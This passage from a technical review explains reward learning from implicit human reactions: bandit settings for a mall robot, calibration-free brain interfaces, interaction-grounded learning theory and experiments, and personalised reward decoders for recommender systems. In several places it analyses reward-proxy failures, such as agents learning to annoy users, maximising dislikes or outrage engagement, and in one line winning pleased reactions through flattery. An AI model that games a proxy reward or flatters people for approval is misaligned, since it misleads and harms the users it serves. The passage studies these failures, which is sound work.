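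The robot chose its settings by Thompson sampling, a standard method for bandit problems. The method keeps a probability distribution over each setting's true success rate, and this distribution narrows as the robot uses the setting in more conversations. Before each conversation, the method draws one random value from each distribution, and the robot uses the setting with the highest value. The robot therefore uses promising settings often and still tries uncertain ones occasionally. The table gives the share of conversations in which the robot used each setting, with the success rate in brackets. There were 467 to 480 conversations per reward.

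| Setting | High rating | Goodbye or thanks | Two turns each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 9% (41%) | 20% (33%) | 42% (60%) |
| Slow, detailed | 8% (49%) | 2% (0%) | 2% (25%) |
| Normal, concise | 20% (63%) | 31% (39%) | 21% (56%) |
| Normal, detailed | 50% (61%) | 22% (36%) | 4% (50%) |
| Fast, concise | 3% (38%) | 24% (39%) | 6% (44%) |
| Fast, detailed | 9% (56%) | 2% (0%) | 25% (60%) |

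The robot mostly spoke at normal speed when the reward was based on ratings. It favoured concise answers when the reward was based on goodbyes, and alternated mainly between slow, concise speech and fast, detailed speech when it was based on turns. Song and colleagues suggest that long answers hinder a clean ending, and that slow speech gives visitors time to ask another question while fast, detailed speech gives them more to ask about. But the reward based on turns also counts it as a success when a visitor has to repeat a question because the first answer didn't help.

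Some of these preferences rest on very little data. Each setting was meant to get five trial conversations at the start. Under the second reward, two of the detailed settings failed all five. If every success rate is considered equally likely at first, five failures in a row lower a setting's expected success rate to one in seven. The robot tried these two settings only seven more times in total.

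The researchers also ran the robot for 450 conversations in which it used all six settings about equally often. Each setting has the same number of conversations under all three rewards, so the same conversations appear to have been scored in three ways. In these conversations, the two fast settings ranked first and second under every reward. Fast, concise speech earned a high rating 74% of the time, compared with 38% when the robot was learning from ratings. Fast, detailed speech led to a goodbye 47% of the time, though it had never done so before.

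Most of these conversations took place on holidays and most of the others on weekdays, so Song and colleagues consider the comparison unfair and leave it to an appendix. But the three learning runs also involved different visitors, so it is hard to say how much of the difference in this mall came from the reward signals. The choice of signal should matter, because rewarding goodbyes encourages a robot to wrap up a conversation, while rewarding turns encourages it to keep talking.

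## Learning what a reaction means without being told (2021–2024)

In interaction-grounded learning, an agent tries actions, observes how people react and works out from the statistical pattern which reactions mean satisfaction. It relies on assumptions about people, whereas the taxi agent that learned from faces needed examples with known rewards, and the talking robot in the mall needed a designer to decide that a goodbye was a good sign. Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) proposed the approach in *Interaction-Grounded Learning* for signals that a designer could hardly list in advance, such as one person's particular ways of showing pleasure or annoyance to a smart speaker.

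### Brain interfaces without calibration

Seven years earlier, Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues had shown in *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* (2014) that an agent can learn a task and the meaning of a person's signals at the same time. The agent moved around a 25-cell grid. The user knew which cell was the target and mentally judged each move as right or wrong, while electrodes recorded the brain's response. At the start, the agent had no information about the target or what this user's error-related potentials looked like.

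For each of the 25 possible targets, the program works out which of the agent's past moves would have been right and labels the recorded signals accordingly. Under the true target, the signals labelled "right" resemble one another and differ from those labelled "wrong", whereas a false target mixes the two kinds of signal in each group. The program therefore favours the target that separates the two groups most clearly.

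This can fail when two targets are mirror images. In a corridor, if the user wants the agent to reach the bottom, assuming they want the top swaps every label but leaves the two groups just as distinct. Grizou and colleagues avoided this by giving the agent an extra action, "target reached", which is correct in only one cell.

Four people used the system for five targets each. It found the right target all 20 times, after 85 moves on average, whereas ordinary calibration takes 300 to 600 examples before the agent can start. The agent had to choose moves that would help it distinguish between the possible targets. In simulations with recorded brain signals, an agent that always headed for the most probable target identified none within 400 moves.

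Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues (2015) tested a revised version on eight people in *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*. This version also used the fact that signals after errors have more power on average, which helps to identify which group of signals follows errors. In 500 moves, the agent reached an average of 6.9 right targets and 1.5 wrong ones. The first target took 165 moves and later ones about 60, because by then the agent had a decoder. When the researchers simulated an ordinary calibration with the same recordings, the calibration took up time and the agent reached only 4.0 right targets, but it also reached only 0.1 wrong ones.

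The method needs a complete list of possible goals, because people can't teach the program a goal that isn't on it. The program must also be able to work out the right moves for each goal. The method also assumes that users don't change their minds on the way to a target.

### The setting and its assumptions

Interaction-grounded learning drops the list of goals and treats the problem as a contextual bandit with a hidden reward. In each round, the agent sees a context $x$ and chooses one of $K$ actions. The person is then either satisfied or not, represented by a latent reward $r$ of 1 or 0. The agent sees only the person's reaction $y$, which can be anything from a single noise to a long list of EEG measurements. The aim is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest success rate $V(\pi)$, defined as the average latent reward.

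For example, suppose that somebody mumbles a request for one of ten songs and a speaker plays one of them. The person then either hums or clicks their tongue, and nobody has told the speaker which of these is the good sign. Xie and colleagues prove that an agent can learn in such a situation under three assumptions:

- The reaction carries information about the latent reward. The person must hum more often after the right song than after the wrong one, or less often.
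- Once the latent reward is known, the reaction doesn't depend on the context or the action. A satisfied person hums just as often whichever song they asked for, and a dissatisfied one clicks their tongue just as often whichever wrong song they got.
- Random actions usually fail. With ten songs and one right answer, a speaker that picks at random satisfies the person 10% of the time.

### Why the right interpretation wins

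Let the decoder's output $\psi(y)$, a number between 0 and 1, be its estimate of the latent reward. Let $\psi_1$ be the average output when the person is satisfied and $\psi_0$ the average when they aren't. Because of the second assumption, these two averages are the same for every policy. The average decoded reward of a policy is therefore

$$V(\pi,\psi) = V(\pi)\,\psi_1 + \big(1 - V(\pi)\big)\,\psi_0$$

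The agent can't simply look for the policy and decoder that make this as large as possible, because a decoder that outputs 1 for every reaction would get a perfect score. Xie and colleagues use the gain over a random policy instead. Writing the formula once for each policy and subtracting gives

$$V(\pi,\psi) - V(\pi_{\text{random}},\psi) = \big(V(\pi) - V(\pi_{\text{random}})\big)\,\big(\psi_1 - \psi_0\big)$$

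The agent can estimate the left-hand side from what it observes. The right-hand side is the true gain multiplied by the decoder's quality, and the agent can observe neither. A decoder that outputs 1 for everything has a quality of 0, so the left-hand side is also 0. Any decoder with a positive quality ranks policies correctly, because its mistakes shrink all the differences between policies by the same factor.

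Suppose the person hums after 90% of right songs and 20% of wrong ones. A decoder that counts a hum as 1 and a click as 0 then has a quality of 0.7. A speaker that always plays the right song has a true gain of 0.9. Its decoded gain is 0.63, because hums follow 90% of right songs and 27% of randomly chosen ones.

However, two negative numbers also have a positive product, so a decoder that reverses the meaning of every reaction, combined with a policy that always picks a wrong song, shows a gain too. The table compares the two solutions for a person whose reactions are perfectly reliable.

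| Situation | Success rate of random actions | Score of the right solution | Score of the inverted solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten actions, one right | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Three actions, one right | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Two actions, one right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ten actions, seven right | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A speaker that picks at random from ten songs hears hums 10% of the time and clicks 90% of the time. Learning to play the right song raises hums by 90 percentage points, while learning to play wrong ones raises clicks by only 10. The larger gain identifies the hum as the sign of satisfaction. With two songs, the speaker can raise either noise from 50% to 100%, so it can't learn whether the person is pleased or annoyed, however much data it collects. This is a failure of identifiability, since satisfaction and dissatisfaction would produce the same observations.

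The result is worse in the last row, where the person would be happy with any of seven songs. The agent finds that clicks are the noise it can increase most, so it learns with high confidence to annoy the person.

Xie and colleagues therefore require the best policy $\pi^*$ and the best decoder to satisfy

$$\big(V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_{\text{random}})\big)\,\big(\psi_1^* - \psi_0^*\big) \ge V(\pi_{\text{random}}) + \eta$$

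for some margin $\eta$ greater than 0. The right-hand side, apart from $\eta$, is the highest score that any inverted solution could reach. For the ten songs and a perfect decoder, $\eta$ is 0.8. So the designer doesn't have to say what any particular reaction means, but does have to know that random actions mostly fail.

### Exploring and exploiting

The algorithm, called E2G (Explore-Exploit Ground learning), repeats three steps:

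1. Take one random action and record the context, the action and the reaction.
2. Find the policy and the decoder that together have the largest decoded gain on all the random actions so far.
3. Follow that policy for a number of rounds, then go back to step 1.

In the second step, the algorithm uses the actions it chose at random to estimate how well a policy would have done. It uses only the rounds in which the random action matched the one the policy would have taken. With $K$ actions, this happens about once in $K$ rounds, so the algorithm counts each of these rounds $K$ times.

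At first the algorithm skips the third step, because it needs enough data to rule out the inverted solution. After this stage, the stretches of exploitation become longer and longer. The initial stage takes about $2K^2/\eta^2$ random actions, ignoring a logarithmic factor, which is roughly 310 for the ten songs. If several songs were acceptable and a random one satisfied the person 45% of the time, $\eta$ would be 0.1 and the number would rise to 20,000. With two songs, $\eta$ is 0 and the algorithm never gets past the initial stage.

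Xie and colleagues prove that the regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than roughly

$$\frac{K^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}}{\psi_1^* - \psi_0^*} + \frac{2K^2}{\eta^2}$$

The average regret per round shrinks towards zero, but slowly, since halving the bound's main term takes eight times as many rounds. A decoder quality of 0.5 doubles that term. The bound depends on $T$ in the same way as it does for the ordinary bandit algorithm that Xie and colleagues adapted, so hiding the reward increases the data needed without changing the basic rate.

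### Learning to read digits from pictures

Xie and colleagues tested the idea with images of handwritten digits. The context is an image, and the agent has to name the digit, so there are ten actions. The reaction is another image, a handwritten 1 if the answer was right and a handwritten 0 if it was wrong. The agent is not told what either picture means.

After 60,000 random guesses, the learned policy classified 82.2% of new digits correctly. A bandit algorithm that saw the rewards reached 85.6%, and ordinary supervised learning, which is given the correct label for every image, reached 90.6%. These are averages over 16 trials, and the difference between the learned policy and the bandit algorithm is smaller than the typical variation from trial to trial. Hiding the reward made little difference to accuracy here, but the reactions fitted the assumptions exactly and did not come from people.

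Even so, training easily got stuck in the inverted solution. That solution scores lower overall, but small adjustments to the policy and decoder don't lead out of it. Xie and colleagues fixed this by swapping the decoder's outputs whenever it marked more than half of the random guesses as successes, since most of those guesses must have been wrong. They also restarted training whenever the score stayed too low.

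### Why it isn't enough to sort the reactions

Xie and colleagues prove that clustering feedback without looking at the contexts or actions can't work in general. But pictures of 0 and 1 look different, so a program could have sorted them into two groups this way, and an ordinary bandit algorithm could then have treated one group as rewards.

The proof uses ten versions of the digit task, one for each digit. In version 3, a right answer produces a picture of a 3, and a wrong answer produces a picture of any of the other nine digits with equal probability. An agent that guesses at random is right 10% of the time, so it sees a 3 in 10% of rounds. The remaining 90% are split evenly among the other nine digits, so each of those also appears in 10% of rounds. The agent therefore sees all ten digits equally often in every version.

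A program that uses only the pictures can't distinguish the versions, so it must use the same decoder for all of them. That decoder gives some digit the lowest score. In the version where this digit means success, the policy that the decoder scores highest gets every answer wrong. More data or a better clustering method wouldn't help.

Interaction-grounded learning can solve all ten versions because it also uses the contexts and actions. In version 3, an agent that learns to answer correctly raises the frequency of 3s from 10% to 100%. The frequency of any other digit can rise only from 10% to 11%, which happens when the agent always answers wrongly. Even if the decoder counts all nine other digits as successes, the gain is only 10 points.

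### Reactions that also reveal the action

The second assumption is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose an agent guesses from a brain scan which number a person is thinking of, and shows its guess on a screen. The next scan reflects both the person's judgement of the guess and the number they have just seen. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) presents a version that allows for this. The reaction may depend on the latent reward and the action in any way, but once both are known, it may not depend on the context.

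Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If the reaction only repeated the context and the action, the agent would learn nothing from it, even if the two together determined the reward.

A small example shows how the 2021 method fails. There are ten contexts and ten actions, and action 3 is right only in context 3, and so on. The reaction to action 3 is the number 3 if the action was wrong and 4 if it was right, and the other actions follow the same pattern, with 1 coming after 10. A perfect policy produces every number equally often. So does a random one, which means that the perfect policy has no decoded gain under any decoder. But an agent that always takes action 3 sees the number 3 in 90% of rounds instead of 10%. With a decoder that treats 3 as a success, it gains 0.8, so the old objective prefers an agent that does the same thing for ever. (The paper puts the gain of such a policy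 at 0.9 because it counts every choice as correct, but the conclusion is the same.)

The new method handles each action separately. For all the rounds in which the agent took action $a$, it trains two functions. One of them, $f(x)$, predicts from the context whether the action was right, and the other, $\psi(y)$, decodes the same thing from the reaction. Training makes them agree more on real pairs of context and reaction than on pairs shuffled at random. If $p$ is the share of these rounds in which the action was right, the quantity it maximises is

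$$\mathbb{E}[f\psi] - \mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[\psi] = p(1-p)\,(f_1 - f_0)\,(\psi_1 - \psi_0)$$

where the subscripts again mark averages after success and failure. Once the action is fixed, only the latent reward connects the context with the reaction, so the two functions can agree better than chance only by picking up the latent reward. Shuffling rules out the trivial solution in which both always give the same answer.

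In the example, the reactions to action 3 are 3s and 4s, and the 4s occur only in context 3. Matching "context 3" with "reaction 4" gives a score of 0.09, but so does matching "any other context" with "reaction 3", so the agent still has to find out which reaction is the good one. It again assumes that the action usually fails, and therefore takes 4, the rarer reaction, to mean success.

Conversely, if the designer knows that an action is right most of the time, the more common reaction is the good one. For each action, the designer only needs a way of choosing when to take it that succeeds clearly more or clearly less than half the time, and needs to know which.

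Learning about every action separately requires more data. Xie and colleagues prove a guarantee in which the number of examples grows with $K^3$, where $K$ is the number of actions, so doubling $K$ multiplies the number of examples by eight, other things being equal. Their experiments, which turned 271 standard classification datasets into bandit problems, also show this need for data. The reaction in these problems consisted of two numbers, the action and the reward.

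| Method | All 271 datasets | 83 datasets with at least 70,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same answer | 25% | 23% |
| 2021 method | 16% | 12% |
| 2022 method | 36% | 50% |
| Bandit that sees the reward | 58% | 58% |

The 2021 method did worse than always giving the same answer. The newer method came fairly close to the bandit with visible rewards when there was plenty of data.

Xie and colleagues also simulated the brain-scan task with software based on real human recordings. The agent had to guess whether a person was thinking of 7, 8 or 9, and the person's reaction mixed the signal for seeing the guess with the signal for judging it. The new method was right 89% of the time with 1% noise and 64% with 10% noise. The old method stayed at about 33%, the rate expected from guessing.

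### Making independence the objective

Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024) addressed noise in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*. They start from the original assumption that the reaction depends only on the latent reward, and search directly for a decoder under which the data look that way. Let $X$, $A$ and $Y$ be the context, action and reaction, and let $R_\psi$ be the decoded reward. Their method chooses the decoder that minimises

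$$I(Y; X, A \mid R_\psi) - \beta\, I(X, A; R_\psi)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity tells us about another and is zero if they are independent. The first term measures how much the reaction still tells us about the context and action once we know the decoded reward. It is zero if the decoder has recovered the latent reward and the assumption holds. The second term favours decoded rewards that can be predicted from the context and action, which discourages decoding rewards from random noise in the reaction. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms.

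Mutual information is hard to calculate for data like images, so two more networks estimate the two terms while the decoder trains. A decoder and its exact opposite get the same score, so Hu and colleagues, as before, pick the one that marks fewer than half of the random actions as successes.

They tested this on the digit task, adding noise by replacing some reactions with misleading ones. In one variant, the replacement picture depended on the digit in the image as well as on whether the answer was right. For example, a wrong answer to an image of a 4 could produce a picture of a 1, which normally meant success. Without noise, the new method was about as accurate as the 2021 method (81.6% versus 82.2%). When 10% of the reactions were misleading, its accuracy was 65% to 74%, depending on the kind of noise, and it beat the 2021 method in every noisy condition.

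Results often varied by more than ten percentage points between runs. Hu and colleagues suspect that training several networks together makes the method unstable. Removing the second term reduced average accuracy on clean data from 81.6% to 55.7%. Giving the decoder the context and action as well as the reaction also lowered accuracy.

The method finds the decoder that makes the data look as independent as possible, but people's reactions may not be independent. If a person's noises depend more on how loud a song is than on whether they like it, a decoder for loudness will remove more of the dependence than a decoder for satisfaction. The 2022 method has a similar weakness. Someone who is sleepy in the morning may grunt at every song, right or wrong, so the time of day predicts the grunts and the decoder may learn to recognise mornings. The agent couldn't detect the mistake from the score,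 because it has no example of real satisfaction to compare with.

### How well the assumptions fit people

The first assumption is the easiest to accept. Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014) reviewed more than a decade of work on error-related potentials in *Errare machinale est* and found consistent evidence that a system can detect them after a single event. But informative reactions can be too rare to be of much use. Cobot's users reacted to about 5% of its actions. If a person hums after 5% of right songs and is otherwise silent, the best decoder has a quality of 0.05. The main term of the regret bound is then 20 times as large as for a person who always reacts. With ten songs, the decoded gain of a perfect policy is also too small to meet the condition for telling the right solution from the inverted one.

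The independence assumption is most plausible for simple, habitual signals. Xie and colleagues (2021) consider it reasonable for a smart speaker whose user has personal words for approval and disapproval, but unreasonable for raw EEG, where each measurement resembles the one before. Neuroscientists often remove such known influences statistically before analysing a recording, which could make the assumption approximately true.

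Richer reactions such as "I said no dairy" fit these assumptions less well, because they mention both the request and what was wrong with the answer. The 2021 assumption doesn't allow a reaction to reveal either, and the 2022 assumption allows it to reveal only what the agent did.

People's expectations cause a further difficulty. Reactions to MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual dogs depended on the dog's history as well as the quality of the step. If the latent reward is the quality of a step, this violates the assumption, unless the history affects only how satisfied the person is. Defining the latent reward as satisfaction relative to what the person expected might make the reactions fit, but that reward would change as the agent improved, and the theory assumes that it doesn't.

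Whether random actions usually fail depends on the task, and a designer can often judge this in advance. They usually fail on a keyboard controlled by eye movements or brain signals, because only one of many keys is right at any moment. That pattern is much less likely with an assistant whose answers are mostly acceptable. The designer could then assume the opposite, but would have to be sure that most users are satisfied.

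The person reacting also has to put up with the agent's random actions. In the version of the digit experiment where the agent learned as it went along, the agent took 4,000 random actions before it began to use what it had learned. That is more than the number of actions on which Cobot received feedback in five months. Grizou and colleagues' agent needed only 85 moves on average, largely because it had just 25 possible goals and could plan its moves to distinguish them. In their work and its 2015 successor, a total of 12 people reacted to an agent as it learned, while the experiments in the interaction-grounded learning papers of 2021, 2022 and 2024 used simulated reactions.

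The signals must keep their meaning for as long as the agent relies on old data. *Single-Trial Classification of Error-Related Potentials in People with Motor Disabilities* notes that brain recordings can change within a session as the user tires or the contact between electrodes and skin shifts. An agent that keeps learning could adapt, and Xie and colleagues see this continual self-calibration as an advantage of their approach. However, E2G gives a reaction from the first day as much weight as one from today, and its guarantee covers only an environment that stays the same. People may also change their signals on purpose, for instance by humming more clearly once they notice the speaker responding. That would make learning easier, but the theory doesn't yet cover it.

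The original theory also requires a reaction to mean the same thing regardless of who gives it. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) relaxed this requirement. The original theory also assumes that an agent can get a pleased reaction only by satisfying the person, and not by other means such as flattery.

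## People who react differently and interactions of many steps (2022–2026)

A recommender system chooses which articles, videos or posts to show each user and learns from how that user reacts. Few people rate anything, so engineers combine clicks, viewing time and other reactions into one reward, which they usually apply to everyone. Since 2022, researchers in interaction-grounded learning have tried to account for the same reaction meaning different things from different people. They have also begun to handle conversations in which the reaction comes only at the end.

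### One formula for everyone

In August 2026 the social network X published the code that ranks posts in its main feed, including the weights used to score them, Slashdot reported. For each post, a model predicts about sixty things, such as how likely the user is to reply and how long they will look at it. The system multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an analysis of the code, the weights include 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 0.004 for each second of viewing and −234 for reporting the post.

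Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 2% chance of replying, and will probably look at it for ten seconds. These predictions add 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.19 to the score. A 0.1% chance of a report subtracts 0.234, which more than cancels them. The system then adjusts the score further, for instance to lower posts from strangers. But a likely reply adds the same amount whether the user would be agreeing or arguing.

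People often react to what they dislike. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 715 X users about their values and compared the posts in each user's algorithmic feed with those from accounts the user followed. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), people were more likely to engage with posts they disagreed with, and the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with the user's values.

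Clicks are misleading too. *Between Clicks and Satisfaction* (Lu, Zhang and Ma, 2018), a study of online news cited by Maghakian and colleagues, found that people clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time. Persuasive headlines may be one reason, since *Quality Effects on User Preferences and Behaviors in Mobile News Streaming* (2019) found that they draw people to low-quality news. Viewing time depends on an item's length, topic and readability as well as whether people like it.

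Meta measured how often such rules are wrong for Reels, Facebook's short videos, by asking randomly chosen users how well the video they had just seen matched their interests. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), its earlier rules had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that when they classed a video as a match, the user disagreed more than half the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised precision to 63.2% and found 66.1% of the videos that did match, up from 45.4%.

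This model is a reward decoder trained on labelled examples. In a test with over 10 million users, adding its output to the ranking increased high survey ratings by 5.4% and reduced low ones by 6.8%. So asking people helps, but more than a third of the model's positive judgements are wrong. The approach also needs a constant supply of survey answers, and Meta must correct for some kinds of people answering more often than others.

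People also have different habits. Maghakian and colleagues cite one study in which older users clicked on recommendations more than three times as often as younger ones, and another in which men were more likely than women to press "dislike" on YouTube. If a click counts the same for everyone, a system may overestimate how satisfied older users are.

### Working backwards from the reaction

Maghakian and colleagues wanted to learn these differences without surveys. Their personalised version of interaction-grounded learning lets the reaction depend on the person and their satisfaction, but not otherwise on the item. One reader may click on articles they like and another may share them, but the researchers assume that each reader does the same for every kind of article they like.

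The method uses inverse kinematics, a term from robotics for working out which movement would put a robot's arm in a given position. Here, a model receives the person $x$ and the reaction $y$ and predicts which item $a$ the system had shown. Under the assumption above, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(a\mid x,y)=\sum_r P(r\mid x,y)\,\frac{P(r\mid x,a)\,P(a\mid x)}{\sum_{a'}P(r\mid x,a')\,P(a'\mid x)}$$

The first factor is the reward decoder. The fraction is the probability that the system showed item $a$, given the person and the latent reward $r$. Since the item affects the reaction only through the reward, a reaction that helps identify the item must also carry information about the reward.

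Suppose the system shows a reader one of ten articles at random, so each has a prior probability of 0.1. The reader enjoys the football article 70% of the time, the gardening article 50% of the time and each of the other eight 10% of the time. They copy the link to anything they enjoy and scroll past the rest. The ten rates add up to 2, so if the reader copies a link, the probability that it was the football article is 0.7/2 = 0.35, compared with 0.25 for gardening and 0.05 for each of the others. If the reader scrolls past, no article has a probability above 0.12.

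The rule is to infer a non-zero reward when this probability is more than twice the prior. That threshold is 0.2 here, so copying the link to the football article counts as a sign of a non-zero reward.

The factor of two comes from assuming that random items leave each person indifferent more than half the time. When $r=0$, the fraction's denominator is therefore greater than ½, while its numerator is at most the prior. So a reaction that shows indifference can't raise the probability of any item above twice its prior, however rare the reaction is. In practice a system mostly shows items that it expects people to like, so the algorithm reweights the data as if the system had chosen items at random.

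The rule misses some successes. When the reader copies the link to one of the eight less popular articles, the probability is only 0.05, so the system records a reward of 0. The method also assumes that a particular reaction from a particular person always means the same thing. Accidental clicks violate this assumption, and Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that their production data include some.

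Reactions specific to one item cause more trouble. If one of ten videos starts with loud music, people will mute it, and muting then predicts that video far better than chance. The rule infers a non-zero reward whether or not anybody enjoyed the video. Maghakian and colleagues accept that reactions can depend on content, and note that the problem becomes intractable if reactions can depend on the person and the item in any way.

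### Telling dislike from enjoyment

Even without such items, a non-zero reward does not always mean a good outcome. The earlier versions had only two reward states, so they treated anything other than failure as a success. But people ignore most of what a recommender system shows them, so strong dislike is about as rare as strong enjoyment. If the reader hides one advertisement most of the time and hardly ever hides anything else, hiding also passes the threshold. A system with two reward states then learns to show that advertisement more often.

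Maghakian and colleagues first noticed in production data that the two-state version sometimes maximised obviously negative reactions. In a simulation, it switched back and forth between pleasing and annoying users. They therefore used three states: 1 for satisfaction, 0 for indifference and −1 for dissatisfaction.

The threshold separates state 0 from the other two but can't distinguish 1 from −1. To tell them apart, the designer must name a reaction that is definitely negative, such as pressing a dislike button. People must never react this way when satisfied and must do so at least some of the time when dissatisfied. Let $\alpha$ be the share of dissatisfied reactions that include it. When a reaction passes the threshold, the method assigns a reward of $-1/\alpha$ if it is definitely negative and 1 otherwise.

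In one simulation, dissatisfied users pressed "dislike" 20% of the time and skipped the item the other 80%. If both reactions pass the threshold, an unpopular item gets an average reward of

$$0.2\times(-5)+0.8\times 1=-0.2$$

The system avoids the item, even though most of the dissatisfied reactions counted as praise. If a dislike had counted as only −1, the average would have been +0.6 and the system would have promoted it. The designer also has to choose $\alpha$. The system learned more slowly when simulated users pressed "dislike" less often, but it still learned.

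### Simulated readers and a real product

Maghakian and colleagues first tested whether the method could handle people who use the same signal in opposite ways. They turned a standard classification dataset into a task with 100 simulated users, who reacted with one of 100 words. Half the words meant "good" and half meant "bad", but for half of the users the meanings were reversed. The method sorted both the users and the words correctly into two groups.

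A second simulation used Facebook posts from 2016 by five American news outlets. The researchers estimated from the recorded reactions whether each outlet's readers had a good, neutral or bad experience with a post, and simulated readers who reacted accordingly. They treated the angry emoji as the definitely negative signal. For comparison, they trained two systems on rewards modelled on ones Facebook had used. The earlier reward counted an emoji reaction as five likes, and the later one favoured comments.

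Rewarding emoji reactions maximised dissatisfaction among readers of CBS News and CNN, who often used emojis to express it. Rewarding comments worked for CBS News readers but increased dissatisfaction among readers of ABC News, Fox News and *The New York Times*. Only the personalised method did well for all five groups.

The simulated reactions depended only on the group and the reward, as the method assumes, so the test doesn't show what happens when that assumption fails. With real readers, the angry emoji would be a risky choice, because the method treats it as proof that a reader disliked a report, and someone who values a report on a scandal may use it to express anger at the scandal.

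The third test used millions of interactions with a Microsoft product that recommends images. Microsoft Research's *Inferring rewards through interaction* identifies the product as Windows Spotlight. People could click on an image, like it, dislike it or do nothing. The table shows the change in each reaction relative to a reference system.

| Reward | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
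| First comparison: personalised, three states | +6.7% | +2.9% | +7.2% |
| First comparison: personalised, two states | +0.5% | −5.1% | +33.7% |
| Second comparison: personalised, three states | +1.0% | +2.6% | −8.2% |
| Second comparison: clicks only | −2.1% | −4.1% | +31.1% |

The first comparison was with the product's existing system, which used a reward that engineers had tuned by hand. None of the differences between the three-state version and this system were statistically significant. Microsoft Research reports that the method outperforms the hand-tuned reward, but the figures support only the paper's more cautious claim that the two are equivalent. That is still useful because the learned reward took less manual work. The two-state version clearly produced more dislikes than the existing system.

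The second comparison covers different dates. The paper names the clicks-only system as the reference, but that system differs from the reference on every measure, so the reference was probably the hand-made reward again. The three-state version did better than the clicks-only system on all three reactions, including clicks. The researchers didn't know how satisfied these users really were, so they had to assume that more clicks and likes were good, even though they argue that clicks are an unreliable sign of satisfaction.

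### A guarantee for personal reactions

Maghakian and colleagues did not prove how quickly their method learns. Zhang, Luo and colleagues gave the first algorithms with such a guarantee in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024). They returned to two states, satisfied or not, and found that a sharp threshold is a weakness when the probabilities are estimated from limited data.

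Their threshold is $\theta/M$, and the designer supplies both numbers. $\theta$ is a success rate that the best item reaches for every person, and $M$ is an upper limit on the sum of the success rates of all $K$ items. For the reader with ten articles, $\theta=0.7$ and $M=2$ would fit, which gives a threshold of 0.35. The football article reaches it exactly, so if the model estimates the probability as 0.34 instead of 0.35, the inferred reward drops from 1 to 0.

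Zhang and colleagues replace the sharp threshold with a ramp. If $h$ is the estimated probability of the item, the inferred reward is

$$\hat r=\min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\theta/M-h}{\sigma}\right)\right),\qquad \sigma=\frac12\left(\frac{\theta}{M}-\frac{1}{K-M}\right)$$

The term $1/(K-M)$, here 0.125, is the highest probability any item can have after an unsatisfied reaction. The ramp starts at about 0.24, halfway between this value and the threshold, and reaches 1 at 0.35. An estimate of 0.34 now gives a reward of 0.91, so small errors in the model cause only limited errors in the reward.

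With exact probabilities, the inferred reward is never too high, and it is correct for the best item. The football article keeps its average reward of 0.7. The gardening article's reward falls from 0.5 to about 0.06, and the rewards of the other eight fall from 0.1 to 0. These estimates are poor, but they can't make the agent prefer the wrong article.

The guarantee requires $M$ to be less than half of $K$, so most random choices must fail, and $\theta$ to be greater than $M/(K-M)$, which is 0.25 in the example. The model must also be able to represent the true success rates and the correct decoder. Under these conditions, the regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than roughly $(KT/\sigma)^{2/3}$. The original 2021 algorithm has the same dependence on $T$, so allowing for personal reactions doesn't make it worse.

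Two algorithms have this guarantee, and both start by taking random actions. One then settles on a fixed policy, while the other keeps learning and tries an action less often the worse it looks compared with the best one. Zhang and colleagues tested them on a version of the handwritten-digit task in which the reaction depends on the image. A right answer produces a picture of the digit after the one in the image, and a wrong answer produces a picture of the digit before it. A picture of a 5 therefore means success if the image showed a 4, but failure if it showed a 6.

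After 60,000 rounds, the algorithm that went on learning classified 90.3% of new digits correctly, and the other 75.9%. With a sharp threshold instead of the ramp, they reached 89.4% and 72.6%. Accuracy was higher with the ramp in both cases, but there were only four runs each and results varied by several percentage points between runs, so this is weak evidence for the ramp's practical value.

In a second experiment, an agent chose among five answers to each of 20,000 chatbot questions. A large language model wrote one good answer, and a much smaller one wrote four bad ones. The larger model also played the user, writing a reaction to each answer after being told whether the user was satisfied. The agent used half of the questions to learn what the reactions meant and improved its choices on the other half.

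### When the reaction comes at the end

All of these methods treat each interaction as a single decision. But an assistant that books a table may first ask about the date and the number of guests, and the user may react only to the final booking. The assistant then has to use that reaction to learn which questions to ask. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extended the 2024 method to such cases.

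An interaction now has a fixed number of steps, and the latent reward, 0 or 1, comes only at the last one. The reaction may depend on the person, the state in which the last action is taken and the reward, but given these, it must not depend on the earlier steps or the last action. A user who gets the right table must therefore react the same way whether the assistant reached that last state by asking sensible questions or annoying ones.

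The theory also assumes that the probability of each next state doesn't depend on the person. This suits a robot that performs different tasks in the same room, but fits conversations badly because different people answer the same question differently. The paper leaves this case to future work.

The algorithm has four stages:

1. For each possible last state, it learns a policy that reaches this state as often as possible. To do so, it gives itself a reward of 1 for arriving there. It ignores states that it can hardly ever reach, since they make little difference to the total reward.
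2. It goes to each remaining state many times, takes a random last action and records the reaction. From these records, a model learns to predict the action.
3. It converts the predictions into rewards with a ramp like the one from 2024.
4. It uses these rewards to learn a policy for the whole interaction.

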